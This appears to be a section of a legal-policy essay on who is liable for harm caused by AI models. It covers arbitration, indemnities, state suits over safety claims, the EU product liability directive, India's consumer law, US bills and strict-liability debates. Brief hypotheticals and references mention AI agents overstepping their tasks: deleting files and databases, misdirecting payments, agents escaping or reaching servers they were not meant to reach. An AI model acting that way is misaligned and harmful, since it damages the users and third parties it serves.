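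It is less clear whether a victim who has their own account must arbitrate, because OpenAI's clause covers every dispute relating to its services. In 2024 Disney argued that a man had to arbitrate a suit over his wife's death after a restaurant meal because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. Disney dropped the argument after public criticism, so no court ruled on it. A court would probably be reluctant to make a shooting victim arbitrate just because they had once used ChatGPT for something unrelated.

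Injured strangers are also a problem for proposals to rely more on contract. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball explains that courts threw out disclaimers for physical products but software companies still depend on them. He suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts for the commercial use of agents, with terms that match the risk, and that participating developers would get protection from tort claims. One reader objected that the main question is what a negligent developer owes an injured person who has no contract with it. Ball allows for contracts that compensate third parties, but two companies cannot agree to take away a stranger's right to sue, which would require legislation.

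### Business customers and indemnities

Businesses that build on a model usually agree to different terms than consumers do. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, not its consumer terms, cover use of its API, including through other firms (Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025)). OpenAI also has separate business terms. Such contracts can require the business to indemnify the developer against third parties' claims.

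The consumer terms can also require businesses that use the ordinary service to cover the developer's losses. Suppose a tax adviser uses a chatbot to prepare advice, and a client who loses money sues both the adviser and the developer. OpenAI requires business users to cover its losses and legal fees from claims relating to their use of the service. Google requires this only if the business used the service unlawfully or broke the terms. Courts often insist on clear wording before they let a firm recover the cost of its own carelessness, so even OpenAI's broader clause might not cover losses caused by a fault in the model.

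For ordinary goods, indemnity usually shifts the cost from the retailer to the manufacturer. A clause like OpenAI's shifts it the other way, from the developer to the deployer. The injured person can still collect from the developer, but the developer may bear much less of the loss if the deployer can pay.

Selling directly to consumers can leave a developer with a liability cost that it might have transferred to a deployer by contract. Anthropic requires individual users to indemnify it, but few could pay a large judgment, and a court is unlikely to let Anthropic use the clause to take back the compensation it owes an injured user. Competition can also lead sellers to indemnify their customers. Hyperdimensional notes that cloud companies routinely do so for low-risk uses.

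### Claims about safety

A developer that markets to the public is also responsible for what it tells the public. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts, alleging violations of state consumer protection laws (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026).

According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, while its products were harmful. The states object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app, and to its unfulfilled pledge to put more computing power into safety research. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

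OpenAI responded to the eight states' lawsuit by saying that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", but admitted that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). Florida had already sued in June. Texas has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

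These are deception suits, not product liability suits. A state generally has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead consumers, not that the product was defective or caused a particular death. It usually does not have to prove that anyone relied on the statements. In *Benavides*, by contrast, the misrepresentation claim failed because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla told them. The states are also not bound by the arbitration clauses that users accepted. The remedies are mainly penalties and court orders, so a state could win without any injured user being compensated.

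Newsroom America reports that similar consumer protection claims won $942 million from Meta. But the states still have to prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading. A specific claim, for example that a safeguard blocks instructions for self-harm, is easier to disprove than a general statement that a product is safe, which OpenAI could call opinion.

OpenAI's terms warn users about inaccurate output, but the warning may not help OpenAI much if its advertising gave a different impression. Tse was unimpressed by an explanation two links away from Anthropic's sales pages. A parent deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT is more likely to see the age rating than the terms.

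Selling direct does not by itself create this liability, since a developer could make the same claims about a model that reaches the public only through other firms' apps. But a developer with its own app has to describe that app to users and parents, while one that only supplies app makers can leave most of the description to them.

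## Whom statutes make liable

Judges have had to decide who is liable for AI by comparing it with charts, washing machines and metal presses. Legislatures can instead specify by statute which firm is liable. The European Union and India have done this for products in general, and American lawmakers and campaigners have proposed similar rules for AI. Most of these measures make the developer liable because it made the model, whether or not it sold it to the user. Selling directly has more effect on who else the user can sue.

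### Software under the European Union's directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law for products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the old law. A correction in May changed the date from December 9.

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but Article 4 of the final draft of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists it as one. Recital 13, one of the numbered passages in which lawmakers explained their reasons, treats AI systems as software and their providers as manufacturers. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's device or the developer's computers. Free products also count if a business supplies them as part of its commercial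 activity.

The recital also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. So if a chatbot calls a poisonous mushroom edible, its developer can still argue, as in *Winter*, that the harm came from information. The claimant has a better reply than in most American states, because the chatbot is undoubtedly a product and, under recital 32, manufacturers are expected to design software and algorithms so that they do not behave dangerously.

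The directive excludes free and open-source software unless it is part of a commercial activity. Supplying it for money counts as commercial, and so does supplying it for personal data, with a few exceptions such as data used only to improve security. If an app maker builds a non-commercial open model into a paid app, the app maker, not the model's developer, is liable for defects in the model. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a company gives away a model to attract customers. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian software maker's guide to the new law, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify, but is not certain. This resembles Ramakrishnan's view that liability for an open model should depend on the developer's motive.

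### The order of liable firms

Article 8 lists the firms that an injured person can claim from. The first is the manufacturer, which includes any firm that puts its own name on a product someone else made.

| Firm | When it is liable | In the case of a hosted chatbot from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The product is defective | The developer |
| Component manufacturer | Its part made the product defective, and the product's manufacturer added the part or agreed to it | The developer, if its model runs in another firm's app |
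| Importer | The manufacturer is outside the EU | A European firm that brings the chatbot to the EU market |
| Authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | A European firm with a written mandate from the developer |
| Fulfilment service provider | The manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there | None, because there are no goods to store or ship |
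| Distributor | The claimant cannot identify a liable firm in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplying distributor, within a month | Possibly an app store |
| Online platform | As for a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think the product came from the platform or a trader under its control | Possibly an app store |

An American shop can be strictly liable alongside the manufacturer, as Maywood Bell was in *Vandermark*. A European shop is usually liable under the directive only if it fails to name a responsible firm in the EU. An Illinois retailer can similarly leave a case by certifying who made the product.

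If two or more firms are liable, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them, and national law decides how they divide the cost. Under Article 13, a manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes because a third party helped cause the harm. The driver in *Benavides* was a third party and the victims were not at fault, so that rule would have made Tesla liable for all $129 million of the compensation, not just its 33 percent share, whether or not it sold its cars directly.

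### Control after release

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, provided the product is still under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, which the developer of a hosted model always can.

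In the earlier example, the developer had a fix ready on May 10 but did not install it until June 1. Under the directive, it therefore could not defend itself by showing that the model met the standards of March 1, when it was released. It also could not argue that nobody could have discovered the fault in March, because this "development risk" defence takes account of what was known throughout the period of control. But the fix does not by itself prove that the old version was defective, since Article 7 says a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

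Control also affects which law applies. A chatbot released in 2025 would ordinarily stay under the old law. But under recital 40, a substantial modification counts as a new product on the date it happens, whether it comes from an update or from the system's own learning. Developers replace their models often, so most popular chatbots will probably come under the new rules soon. A developer could still dispute whether a particular update was substantial.

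Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer does not take responsibility for another company's tool merely by allowing it to be connected or by recommending a brand. A developer that recommends an email tool for its agent might therefore not be liable for a defect in the tool. It could still be liable for the agent, because a court must consider how other products are likely to affect the agent.

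### Easier proof

The claimant has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, the same kind of accident as in *Escola*.

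The most important presumption for AI applies when technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its connection to the harm, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

This would be of only limited help to a family like the Raines, because American courts already give claimants broad access to a company's records and the family's main difficulty is proving causation. A European court might presume causation if the family showed that it was likely, but OpenAI could use the chat logs to argue that it was not.

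### A direct sale to a European consumer

Suppose a developer in San Francisco with no European office releases an AI agent in January 2027 and sells it on its own website. A freelance designer in Munich subscribes and asks the agent to organise her laptop and adjust her heating. The agent turns the heating off during a frost, deletes files and pays a bill to the wrong account.

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable under the directive? |
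|---|---|---|
| Damage to her flat from a burst pipe | €6,000 | Yes |
| Recovering deleted family photographs | €1,500 | Yes |
| Recreating deleted client files | €3,000 | No, because she used the data for work |
| Payment to the wrong account | €2,000 | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The designer can claim €7,500 of her €12,500 loss under the directive and might recover the other €5,000 under German contract law. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. According to Januschewsky, Austria's draft law also drops the old €500 deductible for property damage. If the designer could have restored the photographs from a backup at no cost, she would probably have had no claim for them. PocketOS could not use the directive, because only people can claim under it, not companies. ActuIA's *Agents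 IA* (2026) notes the same limit for firms that sell agents under their own brand, which are liable without fault for injuries but not for money that the agent loses.

As the manufacturer, the developer is liable for the €7,500. It cannot rely on its terms of service, because Article 15 forbids contracts from limiting or excluding liability to an injured person. Anthropic's $100 minimum cap, for example, would have no effect on this claim.

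Collecting the money is harder. The developer put the agent on the European market itself, so there is no separate importer to claim from. If the developer has no property in Europe, the designer may have to ask an American court to enforce a German judgment. If she had bought the agent from a European reseller, she could have claimed from the reseller, either because it was the importer or because it could not name a responsible firm in the EU.

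In practice, large developers are easier to sue in Europe. OpenAI, for example, deals with European users through an Irish subsidiary, which a court might treat as the importer. The EU's AI Act also requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a European representative. The directive's definition of an authorised representative covers anyone with a written mandate for specified tasks, so a claimant could argue that the representative appointed under the AI Act is liable too. Claimants are most likely to have nobody in Europe to sue when a small foreign developer ignores these rules.

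If a Munich company had built the agent on the developer's model, the developer would have a defence that it lacks here. As the manufacturer, the Munich company would be liable for the whole product, including the model. The developer would be liable only if the model was defective and made the agent defective, and it could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design or the Munich company's instructions. This is close to the American component rule.

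### Which countries have adopted the directive

A directive requires each member state to pass its own law, and the deadline is December 9, 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted the countries in late summer:

- Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished.
- Twelve countries had draft laws, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland.
- Seven, including France, Austria and Ireland, had taken first steps but had not published a draft.
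- Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany's parliament has since passed its law too, on October 8, and the government published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry released a draft in October, but by December 4 the government had not yet introduced a bill in parliament.

Missing the deadline matters because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. An Austrian injured by a new chatbot in January might have to rely on a 1988 statute, and people have long disputed whether that statute treats software as a product. Courts must interpret such statutes in line with the directive as far as they can, and someone harmed by the delay may be able to claim compensation from the state.

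Countries also have some choice over details. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Finland's draft has no development risk defence, while most others keep it. Denmark's draft would also make distributors liable unless they can show they were not at fault, though Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this. Under that rule, a Danish user would have more to gain from an intermediary.

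### The gap for internal models

The directive covers some products that nobody sells. It counts a firm that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and it can apply to a product when a business first uses it in the EU. A developer might therefore be liable for an unreleased AI sales agent that talked to people on European message boards, though its liability under American law is doubtful.

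It would be less useful after an incident like the Medicare breach. The developer could say that it had used the agent only in California, even though the agent reached a server in Europe, and a government agency could not bring a claim in any case. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to bring, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving agents, some of them during testing. Members of the European Parliament were divided over the idea in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

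### India's Consumer Protection Act

India's Consumer Protection Act, 2019, which is already in force, makes manufacturers, sellers and service providers liable. Because it covers both defective products and deficient services, a claimant does not have to prove that a chatbot is a product.

Kumar and colleagues try to fit AI companies into these categories. They think model developers and suppliers of training data could both be manufacturers. A firm that fine-tunes a model could be a seller, and also a service provider if it offers the service itself. A company that only uses a fine-tuned model to serve its customers would be a service provider. No Indian court has tested this classification, and Kumar and colleagues know of no consumer cases about AI in India. Their treatment of fine-tuning is questionable, because a firm that changes how a model behaves is doing more than selling it.

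A developer that sells its own chatbot could be all three at once. It would be liable as the manufacturer no matter who sold the chatbot, but selling directly would also make it responsible for the service. However, direct sales may remove a local defendant. Under section 86 of the Act, a seller that did not make the product can be liable if the manufacturer is outside the reach of Indian law, but there is no such seller when a foreign developer deals directly with Indian users.

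The Act does not cover services that are free of charge, so Kumar and colleagues warn that it may exclude incidents involving free AI applications. Calling the application a product might not help, because the Act defines a consumer of goods as someone who buys them or uses them with the buyer's permission. This is a serious limit for chatbots, since most people use the free versions. If a free user and a subscriber received the same harmful answer from the same model, only the subscriber might have a claim under the Act, while EU law would cover both.

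The Act also excludes economic loss, and people who buy for a commercial purpose generally do not count as consumers. Kumar and colleagues list a coding agent that deletes a database as a possible claim, but a company like PocketOS would struggle to bring one under these limits.

They call the American chain-of-distribution doctrine "a useful approach" to harm with several contributors, but do not formally recommend that India adopt it. The doctrine would help an injured patient who could not tell whether the hospital, the device maker or the model developer was at fault for a wrong diagnosis. But they describe it as covering everyone who helped get the product to the consumer, which is broader than American law. Texas, for example, would not hold Amazon liable as a seller of other merchants' goods. Their main question is how to divide liability in proportion to each firm's role, which the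 United States handles through separate rules on contribution, not through this doctrine.

### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed US federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. A developer could be liable for a careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous.

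The last of these, strict liability, would apply under section 101(d) even if the claimant "did not purchase the covered product directly from the developer". As under section 402A of the Restatement, liability would not depend on a direct sale.

A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, or if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. In the case of an insolvent or unreachable developer, the deployer can owe everything the developer would have owed. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the court must dismiss a deployer that did nothing wrong. This rule is much like Texas's innocent-seller statute and has the same consequence for direct sale, since a user who bought from an insolvent developer has no deployer to recover from. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States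 to receive lawsuits, but the agent would not have to pay the judgment.

The bill would change the law most for financial losses. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so PocketOS could sue Anthropic for lost business even without a contract between them. PocketOS would still have to prove carelessness, a broken warranty or a defect.

The bill would bar contracts from waiving rights under it, dictating where a claim is heard or unreasonably limiting liability. A federal statute can override the federal law that protects arbitration agreements, so the bill would probably defeat OpenAI's arbitration clause. It is less clear whether the bill would void an indemnity from a deployer, because an indemnity changes who finally pays without limiting what the injured person can recover.

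The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* still lists it there. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. According to the National Law Review, the bill would apply to suits filed after its enactment even if the harm occurred earlier, which could raise constitutional objections.

### California's AB 316 and other federal proposals

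A narrower California law, AB 316, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make anyone a manufacturer or remove the need to prove a defect or carelessness. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else.

AB 316 treats a developer the same whether it sold the model to the user, supplied it to an app maker or used it internally. Its effect is probably modest. It mainly stops AI companies from avoiding liability by saying that their AI acted on its own, much as a carmaker could never avoid liability by saying that the brakes failed on their own.

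Several federal proposals concern harm to people who are not customers. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is only a discussion draft. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Such a rule would fit attacks by escaped agents better than product liability does, because it concerns what the model did rather than how the developer supplied it. The final wording would determine whether it covered models in testing. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

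Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced another bill, which would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal as well as civil penalties. None of these proposals is law.

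### The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. Neither has legal force unless a state enacts it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify the most capable general-purpose models as products, even when a developer supplies them as a service. The developer would be the manufacturer "for purposes of the product liability law", regardless of how the model reached the user. A developer whose model ran inside a bank's chatbot would therefore have the same legal status as one that offered its own app. Under the common law, the bank's developer might be only a component supplier. But the model itself would still have to be defective. If the bank sent one customer's records to another, the developer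 could argue that its model had worked properly.

The developer would stop being the manufacturer only if another firm had substantially altered the model. It would have to prove that

- the change materially affected the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks
- it could not reasonably have foreseen the change
- the change was the proximate cause of the harm

Routine fine-tuning would not count, and neither would any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. A developer that published its weights could hardly claim that it did not expect someone to remove the safeguards. If a company built a new model on top of another developer's, both companies could be manufacturers.

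The bill would also make distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable if they helped cause the harm. In dividing the cost, the court would consider each firm's part in the harm and the defect, what it knew about the risks, and how closely its actions were connected to the injury. The earlier example of a $9 million loss shows how this differs from the AI LEAD Act. Suppose a jury attributes one third of the loss to the developer and two thirds to the app maker:

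| | Claimant can collect from the developer | If the app maker is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Model bill | Probably $9 million | Developer bears $9 million |
| AI LEAD Act | Probably $3 million | Claimant goes without $6 million |

Both texts leave some doubt about how firms would share liability. The AI LEAD Act would make each firm jointly and severally liable only for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which seems to defeat the purpose of joint liability. The model bill limits a firm's liability "to the extent" that it caused the harm, but it also provides for contribution, which would be pointless if no firm ever paid more than its share.

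The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), is confusing on this point. It states that only frontier developers are liable, then a few lines later that distributors and deployers can be jointly liable. The bill's text supports the second statement. Its definition of a deployer includes someone who uses a model personally, so a chatbot user who attacked a stranger could share liability with the developer.

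A clause requiring anyone else in the chain to indemnify the developer would be void. OpenAI, for example, could not use its terms to pass this liability to a business customer, although it could still seek contribution if the customer was partly responsible. Developers would therefore lose one of the main financial advantages of selling through other firms. The ban would not prevent developers from indemnifying their customers.

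Terms that waive claims or fix where they are heard would also be void. The rule against fixing where claims are heard may not survive a challenge, because *Marmet* prevents states from exempting injury claims from arbitration agreements. Another provision would treat harmful outputs as the product of the model, which would answer the argument from *Winter* that information is not a product. Developers could still argue that the outputs are protected speech, because a state statute cannot override the First Amendment.

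### The bill on catastrophic harm

The institute's other proposal, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), does not rely on product liability. It would treat frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity, like blasting with explosives, if a model caused a catastrophe. Victims would not have to prove that the model was defective. The harm would have to reach one of these thresholds, in a single event or over 12 months:

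- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

This bill would make only frontier developers liable, exempting deployers, distributors, cloud providers and users. Developers could not use indemnities to make those parties pay. If several developers contributed to a model, each could owe the full amount and seek contribution from the others. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for five years for any foreseeable catastrophe involving the model or a version derived from it.

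Selling direct would make no difference under the bill, since the developer would be liable through every channel and no intermediary would share the cost. If an app maker deliberately removed a safeguard and 150 people died, the exemption would, oddly, leave only the developer strictly liable. The victims' families could still sue the app maker for negligence, because the bill leaves other claims in place, and they might need to, because damages for that many deaths could bankrupt a small developer.

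## Whether direct sale justifies greater liability for developers

A legislature could make AI developers pay more for harm when they sell directly to the public. Current law mostly does not, since a manufacturer is liable for a defective product no matter who sells it. Anyone arguing for a change would need to show that direct sale strengthens one of the four reasons courts have usually given for holding sellers liable: the seller can prevent the harm, it knows more about the product than the buyer, it can spread the cost of injuries, and the injured person can find and sue it.

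### Preventing harm

Sharkey would place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. She thinks the U.S. Supreme Court did this in *DeVries*, when it required equipment makers to warn about asbestos parts that someone else added.

Suppose 400 firms build apps on a model that sometimes tells users to stop taking prescribed medicine. Training the model not to do this would cost the developer $2 million. If each app maker built its own filter for $50,000, the total would be $20 million, and some of the filters would be bad. The developer should fix the problem, even if it had no app of its own.

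The answer can be different for problems outside the model. A firm that makes a homework app for schools already knows how old its users are and can keep young children out with almost no effort. When a developer runs its own app, keeping them out becomes the developer's job because it makes the app, not because it sells it.

### What the developer knows

Sharkey's other main argument is that product liability forces companies to find out about risks and disclose them. Her example is prescription drugs. Even after a regulator has reviewed the trials, new side effects appear once a larger and more varied group of people takes the drug. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that the Food and Drug Administration cannot closely watch all 11,000 drugs on the market, and that lawsuits help uncover the dangers it misses. For the same reason, Sharkey wants AI developers to keep watching their models after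 release. She thinks lawsuits can produce the information regulators will need to write good rules later.

Direct sale slightly strengthens the case for greater liability because it gives the developer more information about users. A developer with its own app sees complaints, account details and long conversation histories, while one that supplies an app maker may see only the text the app sends it. This is probably the best reason to treat direct sellers differently, but courts can already take it into account, because what a firm knew or should have known matters in both negligence and failure-to-warn claims. A developer that has received 500 complaints about the same dangerous answer will struggle to defend itself, whether the complaints came from its own users or from app makers.

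### Spreading losses and finding a defendant

Selling directly to consumers gives a developer no special ability to spread the cost of liability. Suppose a developer with 10 million subscribers pays $60 million a year in compensation for harm. It could cover this by charging each subscriber 50 cents more a month. If the same people used the model through other firms' apps, the developer could collect the same amount by raising its wholesale prices.

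The last reason, giving the victim a defendant they can reach, does become more important when the developer sells directly. A user who bought from the developer has no retailer to sue, so exempting the developer would leave that user with nothing. This is a strong argument against exempting direct sellers, but a poor one for making them pay more than other developers, because a larger judgment is worth no more to the victim than a smaller one if the developer has no money. Requiring developers to carry insurance would help victims more.

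### Whether liability discourages testing

Ramakrishnan warns that liability can also discourage companies from finding out about risks. A developer that tests its model for dangerous behaviour may create evidence that a claimant later uses to show that the model caused an injury and that the developer knew it could. Proof that the developer knew can also lead to punitive damages. Companies in other industries have the same incentive not to test, but regulators often require them to. AI developers face much weaker rules, although California and New York have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports.

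Strict liability would not remove developers' reason to avoid creating evidence that could be used against them. A claimant would no longer need to prove carelessness, but would still need to prove causation, and evidence of bad conduct would still increase what a jury awards.

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, gives a different reason to doubt the argument that strict liability forces out information. Strict liability is supposed to make the better-informed party use what it knows. If developers do not know how to prevent a kind of harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability works only as a penalty. Choi adds that people who think AI is not ready for the public may want that penalty.

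Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful, arguing in *Catastrophic Liability* that good safety records can reduce a developer's liability. They rely partly on nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation can reduce a company's exposure and make insurance easier to get. Their argument makes sense under negligence, where a developer can use its records to show that it was careful. It is less reassuring when the records show that the developer found a serious problem and released the model anyway, which is the case Ramakrishnan worries about.

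One of Ramakrishnan's own suggestions seems better because it would also make it expensive for developers not to look for problems. A legislature could impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or did not let competent outsiders investigate its risks.

If direct sale carried greater liability, a developer could reduce it by selling through another firm, and would then hear less about how its model was affecting users.

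### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to hold developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable, and not only for defective products. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares these developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger. Such people must pay for the injuries they cause even if they were careful, because the activity is uncommon and remains very dangerous even when done carefully. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he argued that liability law can adapt to AI without new legislation.

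Ramakrishnan describes Weil's two main objections to relying on negligence in order to answer them. The first is that courts in negligence cases look for a precaution the defendant should have taken. If a model does something nobody could have predicted or prevented, there may be no such precaution, and the victim gets nothing. Strict liability would make the developer consider whether to release the model at all.

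Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI does in *Raine*. A developer that admitted it had released a model it could not make safe would risk punitive damages.

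That is a good answer for a model with an obviously large remaining risk. It works less well if the risk looked small and the release looked sensible at the time, because a jury should then find that the developer was not negligent. The victim would bear the loss, whereas Weil would make the developer bear it.

The second objection is about causation. Even if a developer carelessly skipped a safety test, the victim has to show that the test would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody can trace how the model reached its answer. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Some courts are stricter, so Weil's objection still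 has some merit.

Under Weil's theory, a developer's liability does not depend on whether it sells directly to consumers. A blaster is liable to an injured neighbour who bought nothing from it, whether it works for one large client or many small ones.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan's strongest argument against general strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do but collect only part of the benefit. For example, answering questions about safe doses of medicine might save users from $50 million of harm a year, cause $10 million of harm through misuse, and earn the developer $5 million. Under strict liability, offering the feature would lose the developer $5 million a year, so it would probably make the model refuse such questions, and the public would lose a net $40 million. Under negligence, the developer could keep the feature as long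 as it took reasonable care.

Weil answers that governments should subsidise beneficial kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about this feature, because the developer would receive the money whether or not the model answered questions about doses. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers, and governments are unlikely to manage that well.

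Strict liability could be limited to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen, and not cover answering questions about medicine. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself might be abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code is, since defenders need that skill too. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also rejects strict liability for AI across the board, calling it a "siren song".

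Negligence law also leaves gaps, and Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to fill them. He would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, such as a model encouraging a user to commit suicide. He would also give developers a duty to take care to prevent their agents from doing things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. Under existing law, a consumer defrauded by a badly tested sales agent may have no negligence claim, because the loss is only financial. Both changes would apply regardless of how the developer supplied the model.

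Ramakrishnan's argument about benefits applies especially to direct sale. He notes that some people who use consumer chatbots have mental health problems, so a developer probably faces more liability in that market than it would selling equally profitable services to businesses. Stricter liability could push developers out of the consumer market, especially if direct sale carried extra liability. The public might be safer if they left, but it would also lose the benefits of their products, and many of the same people would use the same models through other companies' apps.

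### Choi's focus on the people who build models

Choi thinks debates about AI liability pay too much attention to the technology and too little to the people who design, test and maintain it. He wants courts to ask whether those people were careful enough. This approach suits a model that changes all the time, because courts may have no finished product to examine but can still examine the team's ongoing decisions.

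Choi considers four standards of care. He doubts that developers would know what to do differently under two of them, utmost care and a fiduciary duty of loyalty to the people whose data they hold. Under the third, reasonable care, a jury can find that a whole industry is careless. Under the fourth, customary care, which courts apply to doctors, professionals are liable only if they depart from an established practice in their field, and they may follow a minority school of thought. Choi thinks customary care may suit AI better for now, because experts still disagree about the right methods. Those experts would also have to explain in court what their customs are.

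Deferring to custom seems risky when a handful of competing firms set it. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues cite, a tugboat owner was held liable for having no working radio receiver, even though most tugboats had none. If every large developer spent only a week on safety testing, a customary-care standard might protect them all. A reasonable-care standard avoids this problem but relies more on judges and juries. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in ways nobody intended.

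Choi also describes "liability arbitrage", in which an AI company outsources as much work as it can, such as cleaning training data, so that it can blame contractors for mistakes. A rule based on the sales channel would create a similar opportunity, because developers could reduce their liability by selling through other companies.

### Ball's case for contract

Under the contract system Dean Ball proposes in Hyperdimensional, a developer might promise a florist generous compensation for an agent's mistakes but offer a hospital much less, because mistakes there are more dangerous. Customers would know in advance what they could recover, which Ball prefers to the "casino dynamics" of lawsuits that make a few claimants rich. Legislatures could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish enough about their models for customers to judge the risks.

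Setting liability by contract is attractive for business customers, who can compare offers and buy insurance, but much less so for consumers. Ball acknowledges that consumers have little or no power to negotiate the terms of today's software, and his main example concerns commercial use. Contract is therefore weakest where the developer sells directly to the public. That justifies protecting consumers from unfair terms, but not holding the developer liable for more when the injury is the same.

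Ball also does not expect his system to cover catastrophes. He thinks managers tend to ignore such extreme risks, and that liability gives them only a weak reason not to.

### Charging more for direct sale

Suppose a law makes developers liable for all the harm their models cause when they sell directly to consumers, but makes a reseller liable instead if there is one. A developer expects its model to cause $100 million of harm a year and could halve this by spending $30 million on safety. It could also sell through a small reseller that has $5 million and no insurance.

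| In an average year, with no extra spending on safety | Direct sale | Reseller, liability follows the sale | Reseller, liability follows control of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $100 million | Nothing | $100 million |
| Reseller pays | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| Victims go without | Nothing | $95 million | Nothing |
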